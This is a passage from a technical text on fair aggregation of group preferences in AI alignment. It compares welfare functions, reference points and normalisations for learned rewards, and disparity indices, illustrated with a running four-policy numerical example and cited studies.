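With Δ = 3, P and R have gaps above 3, so each scores the sum of its utilities, which is 12. Q has a gap of 1 and scores 13, so the rule selects it. A committee can debate whether a three-point gap is tolerable more easily than the value of an exponent.

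### Fair chances and fair results

A policy can be fair on average even if every outcome is unfair. Suppose a policy tosses a coin, giving group A a utility of 10 and group B 0 on heads, and the reverse on tails. Each group's expected utility is 5, so maximin applied to the expected utilities gives 5. But one group gets 0 after every toss, so taking the lower utility after each toss and then averaging gives 0.

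The first calculation gives the *welfare of expected utilities*, W(E[u]), and the second gives the *expected welfare*, E[W(u)]. The two are equal for the plain average. For concave welfare functions, which include maximin, generalised Gini and the usual form of Nash welfare (the nth root of the product), expected welfare is never higher than the welfare of expected utilities. The choice of calculation can change which policy ranks first. A policy that always gives both groups 4 scores 4 under either calculation, while the coin toss scores 5 under the first and 0 under the second.

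Researchers disagree about whether to maximise expected welfare or the welfare of expected utilities. Fan and colleagues choose expected welfare because they do not want to call a policy fair when it is unfair in every episode and fair only across many. In *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) reply that this approach "cannot theoretically ensure fairness" because the welfare function is nonlinear, and they maximise the welfare of expected utilities. Weng does the same, as do Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020).

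Nonlinearity explains why the two calculations differ, but not which one is fair. A better argument for using expected utilities is that expected maximin welfare is 0 for both the coin toss and a policy that always gives A 10 and B 0. Most people would call the coin toss fairer when a benefit cannot be divided.

How often the system tosses the coin also matters. If it tosses separately for each request and users make many requests, both groups average close to 5 per request, and expected utilities describe their experience well. If it tosses once, for example to decide which of two dialects the next model will support, one group gets 0 until the model is replaced. Fan and colleagues have the stronger case in that situation, and the safe policy that gives both groups 4 looks better. However, their objective, expected Nash welfare, is harder to optimize. They prove that no efficient algorithm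 can get arbitrarily close to its maximum in every problem (under a standard assumption in complexity theory), whereas the best policy for the Nash welfare of expected utilities can be computed efficiently.

### The price of fairness

Bertsimas and colleagues define the *price of fairness* as the share of total utility lost by choosing a fair policy instead of the one with the highest total. Their limits on this loss depend only on the number of parties n:

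$$\text{Nash: } 1 - \frac{2\sqrt{n} - 1}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{max-min: } 1 - \frac{4n}{(n+1)^2}$$

"Max-min" here includes leximin's way of breaking ties. The formulas give these maximum losses:

| Number of groups | Nash welfare | Max-min |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 11.1% |
| 10 | 46.8% | 66.9% |

*Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) later lowered the limits for Nash welfare to 6.7% for two parties and 46.7% for ten. The max-min limits cannot be lowered, because some problems reach them.

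The loss is large when serving some parties takes far more resources than serving others. In one of Bertsimas and colleagues' examples, a network has three links in a row, each with a capacity of 1. Three users need one link each, and two others need all three links. The highest total is 3, reached by giving each single-link user a full link and the others nothing. Max-min fairness gives each of the five users a capacity of 1/3, for a total of 5/3, which is 44% less than the highest total.

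These are worst cases, and actual losses may be much smaller, as they were in Weng's traffic-light simulation. *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities* (2026) also cites earlier work that constructed a max-min fair allocation with close to the maximum total utility for large problems with random utilities.

The limits in the table assume that each party counts once and that all parties have the same highest achievable utility. If the designer counts users instead of groups, the running example meets neither condition. When each group counts once, total utility is 12 under P and R and 11 under Q, so R doesn't reduce the total and Q reduces it by 8.3%. When each user counts once, R lowers average utility by 7.7% and Q lowers it by 25.6%. According to the 2025 paper, the worst-case percentage loss is largest when one party could achieve very high utility and all the others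 very little.

The limits also assume that the set of achievable utilities is convex, meaning that any mixture of two achievable results is also achievable. Choosing randomly between policies makes the set of expected utilities convex. Without convexity, fairness can reduce total utility by close to 100%, even with two parties. Bertsimas and colleagues describe a resource that is worth 1 to whoever gets all of it but almost nothing to either party when split. Max-min fairness splits it and destroys nearly all its value. A coin toss would keep the full value and give each party an expected 0.5, but a designer who requires every result to be fair cannot use one.

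### What people choose behind a veil of ignorance

Rawls and Harsanyi made opposite predictions about what people would choose without knowing their own position. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested these predictions with 2,508 participants in five online studies. Each participant joined a group of four to harvest trees for a bonus of up to £1.50. The other three members were computer-controlled, though in most of the studies participants believed these members were people. Some fields had many trees and others few, and an AI assistant could help harvest them.

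Participants chose one of two principles for the assistant. It could collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping people who already had good fields, or it could help the most disadvantaged players. Participants in the control condition knew their field before choosing, while the others chose behind a veil of ignorance and learned their field afterwards.

People behind the veil were more likely to choose a principle that helps the disadvantaged, and a majority of them did so. This effect appeared in four of the five studies, with odds ratios of 9.3, 2.6, 2.2 and 4.5. An odds ratio of 2.6 would raise a 50% share to 72%. The estimate of 9.3 came from the small first study and is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 37.6. The fifth study replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed only charts of the results.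 The veil had no statistically significant effect in that study, so people's choices may depend partly on the word "disadvantaged".

Weidinger and colleagues then assigned participants to a new field and asked them to choose again, this time knowing their position. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the disadvantaged now stood to gain from switching. Among them, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% in the control condition. Among people who had chosen the largest harvest and now stood to gain from switching, 29% of the veil group and 33% of the control group kept theirs.

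In the first study, attitudes to risk accounted for only 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil, although Harsanyi's supporters might suspect that people were simply avoiding risk. Mentions of fairness in participants' explanations accounted for 51.2%, and political orientation for 2.5% or less. The comparison overstates the role of fairness, because participants wrote their explanations after choosing and some may have been justifying a choice they had made for other reasons.

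Participants in the experiments chose between only two principles, so the results cannot show whether people would prefer maximin to generalised Gini or Nash welfare. Weidinger and colleagues cite earlier experiments on income by Frohlich and others that gave participants more options and found support for a mixed rule, which guarantees everyone a minimum and otherwise maximises the total. In the running example, a guaranteed minimum of 4 excludes P and L, and R then has the highest average. Raising the minimum to 5 leaves only Q.

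## Choosing the reference point and the scale

The comparison of welfare functions assumed that a utility of 4 means the same benefit in either group. Preference pairs alone cannot justify this assumption, so a designer who compares groups has to choose a reference point and a scale. These choices can change which policy looks fairest.

### What preference data leave open

Because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores, a designer can add any amount f(x) to every score for prompt x, and a different amount for the next prompt, without changing a single predicted choice. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, show that this addition also leaves the result of training unchanged. Under the drift penalty, the best policy is

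$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{start}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}$$

The best policy multiplies the starting model's probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Adding a term f(x) that is the same for every response to a prompt multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, which cancels. Suppose the starting model gives two responses equal probability, β is 1, and the rewards are 2 and 1. The best policy picks the first response 73% of the time, and it does the same if the rewards are 102 and 101.

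Developers who train on one pooled set of preferences never need to know where zero is on the reward scale. Rafailov and colleagues note that earlier work shifted rewards to average zero for every prompt, to reduce their variance. Doing this separately for two groups would make them look equally well served on average, even if one group benefited far less from every response.

The running example shows the damage. Suppose the reward model reports group B's utilities with an unknown constant added. Maximin then compares these lowest utilities:

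| Added to B's utilities | P | Q | R | L | Maximin selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 | Q |
| 4 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 3 | R |
| 7 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 3 | P |

All three rows fit the same preference pairs equally well, so collecting more pairs would not help the designer choose between them.

The formula sets a unit, because a lead of 1 always means a 73% chance of winning the comparison. But this unit measures how consistently people choose, not how much they benefit. Suppose one response leads another by 2 for group B, so that 88% of careful raters prefer it. If a fifth of the group's raters answer at random, only about 80% of the recorded choices favour it, and the reward model learns a lead of 1.4.

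Economists measure utility more finely by asking people to choose between gambles, but this does not make utilities comparable between people either. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* explains that each person's unit of utility remains arbitrary. Choices between gambles give no meaning to the claim that the difference between coffee and tea is twice as great for Alice as the difference between beer and vodka is for Bob. In the running example, doubling B's utilities makes maximin select R, and tripling them makes it select P.

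Some welfare functions need less information than others:

| Rule | Depends on each group's zero | Depends on the groups' relative units |
|---|---|---|
| Average | No | Yes |
| Nash welfare | Yes | No |
| Maximin and generalised Gini | Yes | Yes |
| Alpha-fairness with α other than 0 or 1 | Yes | Yes |

Adding 4 to B's utilities raises every policy's average over users by 0.8, so the ranking stays the same, but multiplying them by 5 gives R the highest average. Under Nash welfare, multiplying B's utilities by 5 multiplies every product by 5 and leaves the ranking unchanged, but adding 7 to them makes the rule select P instead of R.

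*The Sign Estimator* (2025) restates a theorem by Harsanyi that supports adding utilities. If individuals and society both choose rationally under risk, and society treats people symmetrically and is indifferent whenever every individual is, then the only compatible rule is the sum of individual utilities. The theorem does not determine how many of A's units equal one of B's, so a designer who accepts it still has to find a common unit.

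A method can also set its zero point for purely technical reasons. In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) use Nash welfare to combine rewards learned from several parties. Nash welfare needs positive utilities, so they add a constant large enough to keep every party's utility above zero. They point out that the constant cancels from every predicted choice but may change which policy is best. The larger the constant, the more Nash welfare behaves like a plain sum. For example, R gives group A 8 and group B 4, while another policy gives them 12 and 1. Nash welfare ranks R higher, 32 to 12. If the designer adds 25 to both groups' utilities, the other policy ranks higher, 962 to 957, even though it leaves B with almost nothing.

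*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) proposes rules that satisfy "translation independence", meaning that adding the same amount to everyone's reward never changes the ranking. Maximin also has this property, but the property does not help when the unknown constant affects only one group, as in the maximin table above.

### An absolute zero

The next table applies five reference points to the example, assuming that the original utilities are correct and that an older version of the service gave A a utility of 5 and B a utility of 2.

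| Reference point | Aim | Result | Selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute zero | Highest utility for the worst-off group | B gets 5 | Q |
| Each group's own best (9 and 5) | Smallest largest shortfall | Both fall 1 short | R |
| Status quo (5 and 2) | Largest gain for the group that gains least | A gains 3, B gains 2 | R |
| Population share | B's share of all benefit close to 20% | 20% | L |
| Group A's level | Smallest gap between B and A | 0 | L |

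An absolute zero suits benefits that a designer can count, such as correct answers or hours saved. It does not depend on what a group used to get, so past neglect does not weaken the group's claim. But a count of zero may not mean zero benefit. A patient who acts on wrong answers from a medical chatbot can be worse off than one who never asked, although neither got a correct answer.

An absolute zero also ignores how hard each group is to serve. Suppose a third group, C, asks questions that no available model handles well. It gets 2.1 under L and 2 under every other policy, so maximin selects L. Compared with Q, A loses three points, B loses two, and C gains a tenth of a point. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (Mo and Tang, 2024) raises the same objection about prediction. Minimising the error of the worst-served group can amount to minimising the error of one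 hard-to-predict group, however badly the others do. The paper proposes measuring each group's performance against the best that a model trained for that group alone could achieve.

### Each group's own best

A group's *regret* is the amount by which its utility falls short of the best the system could give it. *Minimax regret* selects the policy with the smallest largest regret:

$$\min_{\pi} \; \max_i \; \big(u_i^{\max} - u_i(\pi)\big)$$

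In the example, A could get at most 9 and B at most 5. The regrets of A and B are 0 and 2 under P, 3 and 0 under Q, and 6 and 2 under L. Under R both are 1, so the rule selects R. Group C would not change this, because its regret is never above 0.1. An unknown constant in B's utility would not change B's regret, because it raises B's utility and B's best level by the same amount, but the units still matter.

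Measuring from the best achievable level can also reveal room for improvement that a comparison with the status quo would miss. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked people what they wanted from the US system for allocating donor hearts. By the resulting measure, the current policy achieves 0.66 of what was possible with hindsight, and the researchers' optimised policy achieves 0.95.

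The weakness of regret is that it favours groups whose demands are extreme or take many resources to meet. Suppose the designer discovers policy E, a specialised service that gives B 12 and A only 1. E raises B's best level from 5 to 12. The largest regret is now 8 under both R and E, and 7 under Q, so minimax regret switches from R to Q. A loses two points because B would do better under E, even though E is not chosen.

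Philosophers discuss this as the problem of expensive tastes. Ronald Dworkin argued in 1981 that cultivating a taste for champagne does not entitle someone to more resources than others. The argument is less convincing when the demand reflects a need. Blind users, for example, may benefit far more than anyone else from good image descriptions. Regret is calculated the same way in both cases, so the designer has to decide which policies count towards a group's best level.

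That level is also hard to estimate. The policy with the highest predicted utility for a group tends to be one whose utility the reward model overestimates, and the error is likely to be largest for groups that supplied few comparisons.

### The status quo and the Nash bargain

One possible reference point is what each group gets from the current service or the starting model, which designers can observe. Measuring gains from that level also cancels unknown constants in the groups' rewards. Requiring that no group fall below it prevents the system from making one group worse off to benefit another.

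The main objection is that this baseline preserves past disadvantage. The older service gave A 5 and B 2, so if both groups gain equally, B stays three points behind. The effect is stronger if the current service is P. Group A gets 9 under P, more than under any other policy in the table, so a rule that allows no losses will keep P. Group B's 3 may itself result from earlier neglect, such as a lack of training data in its dialect.

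Bargaining theory treats the status quo as one possible *disagreement point*, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. In 1950 Nash proposed the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over this point:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \prod_{i=1}^{n} \big(u_i(\pi) - d_i\big), \qquad u_i(\pi) \ge d_i$$

Here dᵢ is group i's disagreement level. The Nash welfare of the previous section is the special case in which every dᵢ is zero. (In *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, by Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), "Nash" refers instead to an equilibrium between competing policies.) Changing only the disagreement point is enough to make the rule select any of the three efficient policies in the example:

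| Disagreement point (A, B) | P | Q | R | Selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 2) | 4 × 1 = 4 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 3 × 2 = 6 | R |
| (0, 2.5) | 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 | 6 × 2.5 = 15 | 8 × 1.5 = 12 | Q |
| (5.5, 0) | 3.5 × 3 = 10.5 | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 | 2.5 × 4 = 10 | P |

A group with a high disagreement level does well because each unit it gains is a large fraction of a small total gain. With the disagreement point at (5.5, 0), moving from Q to P multiplies A's gain by seven, from 0.5 to 3.5, and reduces B's by only 40%, from 5 to 3.

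Philosophers have long disagreed about whether fairness should reward a strong fallback. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics*, Richard Braithwaite argued in a 1954 lecture that many questions about distributive justice have the same structure as Nash's bargaining problem. Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* that giving to each according to threat advantage is not a conception of justice. His objection applies strongly to AI services. Speakers of a major language have many more good alternatives than speakers of a minor one. If the disagreement point is what users could get elsewhere, the Nash bargain would give the major-language speakers more because the market already serves them well.

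*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that designers of systems with several objectives have to specify a fallback but usually leave it implicit. A designer who multiplies the groups' rewards without first subtracting anything is using the reward model's zero as every group's fallback, and the preference data did not determine where that zero lies.

### Gains as a fraction of what was possible

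The economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a solution in 1975 that uses both the disagreement point and each group's own best. With two groups, it selects the efficient outcome at which both have achieved the same fraction of their possible gain:

$$\frac{u_A - d_A}{u_A^{\max} - d_A} = \frac{u_B - d_B}{u_B^{\max} - d_B}$$

With the disagreement point at (5, 2), A can gain at most 4 and B at most 3. A and B get 100% and 33% of their maximum gains under P, 25% and 100% under Q, and 75% and 67% under R. No policy in the table gives A and B equal percentages, but R has the highest lower percentage. If the designer can choose between policies at random, using R 90% of the time and Q 10% gives A 7.8 and B 4.1 on average, so each gets 70% of its maximum gain.

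Each fraction divides one difference by another, so unknown constants and units cancel, which makes the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution attractive for learned rewards. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) compares it with minimax regret on census data from 2018. One task was to predict the incomes of workers in North Dakota from their ages, using a single linear model for white and non-white workers. The baseline predicted the average income for everybody. Compared with that baseline, age could reduce the prediction error about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers.

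Minimax regret achieved 82% of the possible improvement for non-white workers and −74% for white workers, whose predictions were therefore worse than the baseline. This happened because the possible improvement was ten times as large for non-white workers. If it is 10 units for them and 1 unit for white workers, the two groups fall short by about 1.8 and 1.7 units, so their regrets are nearly equal. Requiring equal absolute gains causes the opposite problem, because even if white workers got their full 1 unit, non-white workers would get only 1 of their 10 units. Maximising the lower of the two groups' fractions of possible improvement gave both groups 57%.

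North Dakota is an extreme case, but the groups often differed in how much they could gain. Han and colleagues examined 400 combinations of state, grouping and predictor, and in 26% of them one group's possible improvement was more than twice the other's. These experiments measured prediction error, not benefit to the people whose incomes the model predicts, but the same arithmetic applies to utilities.

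With two groups, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also avoids Nash welfare's weakness when a new option appears. If the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the designer can mix P and Q at random, the solution gives A 7.36 and B 4.09. Adding R as an option raises both payoffs, to 7.58 and 4.21. Kalai and Smorodinsky proved that theirs is the only two-party solution that combines this property, called individual monotonicity, with efficiency, equal treatment and independence from the parties' units and zeros.

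Han and colleagues note that no solution has all four properties when there are more than two groups. Equalising the fractions can also lead to a different outcome from maximising the lowest one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics*. Han and colleagues maximise the lowest fraction and break ties by leximin.

A drawback of independence from units is that the fractions stay the same even if serving B well matters five times as much as the recorded utilities suggest. The solution also remains open to the expensive-tastes objection. With the disagreement point at (0, 0), adding policy E lowers B's fraction under R from 80% to 33%, and the choice switches from R to Q, as it does under minimax regret. Finally, dividing by a small possible gain magnifies errors. Han and colleagues' bound on the error from limited data is inversely proportional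 to the smallest possible gain of any group.

Another objection concerns decisions under risk. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) finds that the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are both inconsistent with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for rational choice between gambles, as is any bargaining rule that builds in equal treatment of the parties from the start. Someone who accepts those axioms for society as well as for individuals has a reason to add utilities instead, but must then justify measuring them in a common unit.

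### Population shares and comparison groups

A group's share of the population is a natural reference point when groups compete for something limited, such as places in a feed. If 20% of musicians on a platform belong to one group, a designer might aim to give that group 20% of the exposure. The designer still has to choose the population. Meta's system for housing advertisements, for example, compares the people who saw an advertisement with the people eligible to see it.

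Shares work less well for benefits that one group can gain without another losing. In the example, group B makes up 20% of users but gets 7.7% of the total benefit under P, 11.1% under R and 17.2% under Q. Only L gives it exactly 20%, by reducing A's benefit to 3. A share doesn't measure the amount of benefit, so a designer who uses one also needs a rule that excludes policies such as L.

Health researchers often compare each person with the population average, as *Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses* describes. In the example, group A makes up 80% of the population. Under P, the average is 7.8, so B is 4.8 below it and A is 1.2 above. The average also changes with the policy, so if A lost three points and B gained nothing, B's shortfall would still shrink from 4.8 to 2.4.

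The remaining option is to measure every group against one privileged group, usually the best-off. *The quest for equity in Latin America*, a study of health care reforms in Brazil and Colombia, measures inequality within a country against the part of the population with the best results. This makes sense if the best-off group shows what the system can deliver and other groups want the same thing. Choi and colleagues also anchor their fairness constraints to one group, but their constraints apply to a reward model's accuracy rather than users' benefits.

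If the reference moves with the policy, lowering A's utility counts as progress, and L looks perfect because both groups get 3. The designer can prevent this by fixing the reference at A's current utility of 9. B's shortfall is then 6 under P and L, 5 under R and 4 under Q, so Q ranks first. For international comparisons, the study of Brazil and Colombia uses the best-performing country as the reference, which a domestic reform is unlikely to lower. Fixing the reference does not help when the groups want different things. If A wants short answers and B wants detailed ones, A's utility does not show how well the system could serve B.

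### Normalising learned rewards

Engineers often set the zero and the unit when they normalise the rewards. *MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) explains why maximin training needs normalisation. If one group's reward is lower than another's for every response, maximin depends on the lower reward alone, even if the difference is only an arbitrary constant. The paper describes several normalisation methods from earlier work. The choice among them is not purely technical, because each assumes something about how different people's rewards compare.

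*Z-scores* subtract a group's average reward and divide by the standard deviation, so every group has the same average and the same spread. In the example, B's utilities vary less than A's over the four policies, so after this step a point for B counts as much as 2.8 points for A. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* defends equal variance as the method that most plausibly gives everyone "equal say". That is a good argument when the groups are like voters with equal rights to influence a decision, but equal influence differs from equal benefit. If a medical chatbot's answers affect one group's health and only another's convenience, z-scores treat the stakes as equal.

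Z-scores also depend on which options the designer includes. If the designer computes each group's z-scores over all four policies and adds them across groups, Q has the highest total. If the designer leaves out L, which no sensible designer would choose, R has the highest total. For a language model, the options are the responses that someone happened to collect.

Other scales can also introduce equal weighting. Zilberstein and colleagues gave each participant's utility function a set of weights for outcomes such as deaths on the waiting list. They scaled each participant's weights to add up to 1, since multiplying all of one person's weights by the same number doesn't change that person's choices. But combining people's utilities on that scale gives each person the same total weight, however much the outcomes matter to them.

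Another method subtracts the lowest reward that any response to the prompt receives. This assumes that each group's worst response is equally bad for that group. In the example, the lowest utility is 3 for both groups, and after the subtraction Nash welfare selects Q instead of R. The worst response a language model could write is probably gibberish or abuse, and a reward model trained on few such texts will score them unreliably.

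Designers can also subtract the reward of an answer that a person wrote for the same prompt. Preference data support this method, since preference pairs identify differences between responses to one prompt. But the method assumes that the human answer is equally good for every group. If the writers understand A's needs better, their answers might be worth 8 to A and 2 to B. P then gives each group a gain of 1, while R gives A no gain and Q leaves A two points worse off. Maximin therefore selects P, because the gains are measured from human answers that already neglect B.

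Wang and colleagues use a normalisation that Rafailov and colleagues had introduced for a different purpose:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_{\text{start}}}\!\left[e^{r(x,y')/\beta}\right]$$

The subtracted term is a kind of average of the rewards for the starting model's responses, with extra weight on the high ones. Adding a constant f(x) to the reward raises both terms equally, so it cancels. The result equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under a model trained for that group alone to its probability under the starting model. Since the probabilities in each trained model add up to 1, one group's normalised reward cannot be lower than another's for every response.

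The coefficient β determines the reference point. When β is very large, the subtracted term approaches the starting model's average reward, so the formula measures gains from the status quo. When β is very small, the term approaches the highest reward available, and the normalised reward becomes the negative of the group's regret. Developers usually choose β to control drift and may not notice that it also sets the fairness baseline.

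The starting model also matters, because one that already favours A can make continuing to favour A look fair. We can treat the four policies in the example as four possible responses, with β at 1. If the starting model gives them equal probability, maximin on the normalised rewards selects R, which gives A 0.04 and B −0.11. If the starting model chooses P 85% of the time and each of the others 5%, maximin selects P.

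The lowest-reward, human-answer and MPO methods set only the zero point of the reward scale. They keep the Bradley–Terry unit, so a group whose raters choose less consistently still appears to have less at stake. Dividing a gap by the mean reward removes the unit but makes the result depend on the zero point again. A designer who needs both the zero point and the unit to be comparable across groups has to use evidence from outside the preference pairs, such as graded answers, completed tasks or time saved.

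### Evidence from votes on dividing money

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind tested which division of money people prefer when some start with more than others (*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, 2022). Groups of four people played an investment game. One player received 10 coins each round, and the other three each received 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, depending on the group. Players chose how many coins to put into a common fund, which grew by 60% before a rule divided it among them.

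An absolute baseline pays players for the coins they contribute. A relative baseline pays them for the fraction of their own endowment that they contribute. Suppose the richest player puts in 5 of 10 coins and the others put in both of their 2 coins. The fund holds 11 coins and grows to 17.6:

| Rule | Payout to the richest player | Payout to each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 4.4 | 4.4 |
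| By coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| By fraction of endowment contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate human players, then used reinforcement learning to find the rule that won the most votes from these simulated players. The AI's rule broadly followed the relative baseline, but it paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their endowment. New groups of people then played under the AI's rule and one of the three rules in the table, and voted on which to use again. The AI's rule won 66.2% of the votes against the equal split, 60.8% against payment by coins and 54.5% against payment by fraction. In the most unequal groups, it won 47.4% against payment by fraction, but the difference was not reliable.

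These results give some support to relative baselines, at least when starting advantages come from luck, as they did in the game. In pilot experiments, people's votes depended most strongly on their payout divided by their endowment. But Koster and colleagues built this pattern into the simulated voters, so we would expect the AI to find a rule that suits it. The votes of real people are a better test, though three of the four voters in every unequal group had the smaller endowment and stood to gain from a relative rule. The AI's rule also penalised low contributions, so its win over payment by coins may not be due to the baseline alone.

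In another experiment, the researchers trained a rule on simulated players who maximised their own earnings. In unequal groups, that rule paid mainly the three poorer players, and the richest player soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone. Of 736 participants, 57.2% preferred the original AI's rule. The richest player could always keep the 10 coins, which limited what any rule could achieve for the others. Users of an AI service can also leave, so a designer needs to know A's alternatives to predict whether A will stay under Q, even if the designer gives those alternatives no moral weight.

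## Measuring disparities between groups

A designer needs a measure of disparity to monitor a service, set a limit on unfairness or write a penalty into the reward. Learned rewards have arbitrary zeros and units, and changing these can affect similar-looking measures very differently. Most measures also exaggerate the disparity when groups are small.

### Indices of disparity

The *largest gap* is the highest group utility minus the lowest, the *ratio* is the lowest divided by the highest, and the *worst-group level* is the lowest utility. The four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines uses a ratio. Under this rule, selecting one group at less than 80% of the rate for the most favoured group counts as evidence of adverse impact. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) reports that fairness researchers now use the rule well beyond employment, and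 that they commonly accept a gap of less than 0.1 in the rate of favourable decisions.

Three other indices divide a measure of spread by the average:

$$\text{CoV} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}, \qquad G = \frac{1}{2n^2\mu}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}|u_i - u_j|, \qquad \text{FI} = \frac{1}{1+\text{CoV}^2}$$

Here μ is the average of the n group utilities and σ is their standard deviation. CoV is the *coefficient of variation* and G is the *Gini index*. FI is a *fairness index* used in federated preference training, where a central server trains one model on rewards from several groups without collecting their raw data. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment of LLMs* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) calculates FI for each question and then averages it over questions.

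The table applies the measures to the running example, counting each group once. The last two columns show the results after adding the same amount to both groups' utilities and after multiplying both by the same number.

| Measure | P (9, 3) | Q (6, 5) | R (8, 4) | L (3, 3) | After adding | After multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap | 6 | 1 | 4 | 0 | Same | Changes |
| Ratio | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 1 | Changes | Same |
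| Worst-group level | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 | Changes | Changes |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0 | Changes | Same |
| Gini index | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0 | Changes | Same |
| Fairness index | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1 | Changes | Same |

Policy L scores perfectly on every measure except the worst-group level, although its only difference from P is that group A is worse off. Philosophers call this *levelling down*. A designer can prevent this by combining an index with the average. For example, multiplying the average by one minus the Gini index gives 4.5 for P, 5.25 for Q, 5 for R and 3 for L. With two groups, this is the same as generalised Gini welfare with weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

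The fairness index can make unequal policies look fairer than they are. Srewa and colleagues switch to a plain average of the groups' rewards once the index reaches 0.9, and policy R scores exactly 0.9 while giving A twice as much as B. *APPA* later raised the threshold to 0.99, which R fails and Q passes. When no utility is negative, the index also cannot fall below 1/n, although Srewa and colleagues describe 0 as maximum unfairness. With two groups, giving everything to one of them still scores 0.5.

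Adding a constant to the utilities can make the threshold useless. If a designer adds 24 to both groups' utilities under P, the gap is still 6, but the fairness index rises from 0.80 to just over 0.99. The ratio, the coefficient of variation and the Gini index also change when a constant is added, so these measures need a utility scale with a meaningful zero. The gap does not need one as long as any unknown constant is the same for both groups. Utilities inferred from preference pairs can have a different unknown constant for each group, which makes the gap arbitrary too.

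Even when the utility scale has a known zero, whether inequality appears to grow can depend on whether it is measured as a gap or a ratio. Under P, the two groups' utilities are 3 and 9. If a better model doubles both, the gap grows from 6 to 12 and the ratio stays at 0.33. If it adds 4 to each, the gap stays at 6 and the ratio improves to 0.54.

Ratios also depend on whether the designer counts successes or failures. In Koul's dialect test, Claude Opus answered 60.2% of questions correctly in standard English and 48.4% in Indian English. The ratio of correct answers is 0.804, which just passes the four-fifths rule. The ratio of wrong answers, 39.8% to 51.6%, is 0.77, which would fail it. The gap is 11.8 percentage points either way.

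This problem is acute for the fairness index, because some of the rewards in Srewa and colleagues' study are distances, for which lower is better. Suppose a model's answers are 0.02 from one group's opinions and 0.06 from another's. The index is 0.80, the same as for P. If the same results are expressed as closeness (0.98 and 0.94), the index is 0.9996. Other rewards in the study can be negative, so their average may be close to zero, which makes the coefficient of variation very large. *APPA* rescales its rewards to run from 0 to 1, caps the coefficient at 10 and skips questions with an average below one millionth.

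Averaging over questions can also hide differences between groups. On a survey of opinions in different countries, *APPA* reports two versions of the Gemma-2-2B model whose worst-served countries were 0.026 and 0.027 below the average, but whose fairness indices were 0.9995 and 0.9695. The second model may have served different countries badly on different questions, which would lower the index but even out in each country's average. Whether that is unfair depends on whether fairness is judged by each outcome or by expected utilities.

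Designers can also use the generalised entropy index, which can be split into inequality within groups and inequality between groups. Another option is the shuffle distance used for Meta's housing advertisements, which compares shares of an audience rather than levels of benefit.

### Parity criteria for rewards

Research on fair classification usually starts from decisions such as granting a loan. *Demographic parity* requires the lender to approve the same share of each group. *Equalised odds* requires equal approval rates across groups among people who would repay, and among those who would not. *Conditional parity* requires equal approval rates across groups among people who are alike in some legitimate respect, such as income.

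A reward model gives scores rather than approvals, so researchers have had to adapt these criteria. In *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) apply demographic parity to the scores. If the responses to each group's prompts are equally good, the average score should be about the same for every group.

Choi and colleagues apply it to predictions instead. For each preference pair, let p be the probability that the reward model gives to the response the person actually preferred. The disparity is the largest difference in average p between any two groups i and j:

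$$\Delta_{\text{DP}} = \max_{i,j}\,\big|\,\mathbb{E}[p \mid \text{group } i] - \mathbb{E}[p \mid \text{group } j]\,\big|$$

Adding a constant to all of a group's scores changes Song and colleagues' measure but not p, so a reward model can satisfy one version of demographic parity and fail the other.

A perfect reward model can also fail Choi and colleagues' version. Suppose 90% of raters in group A agree on which response in each pair is better, but only 60% do in group B. A model that predicts exactly these percentages gives the recorded choices an average probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 in A and 0.52 in B. Closing this gap would require the model to understate agreement in A or overstate it in B.

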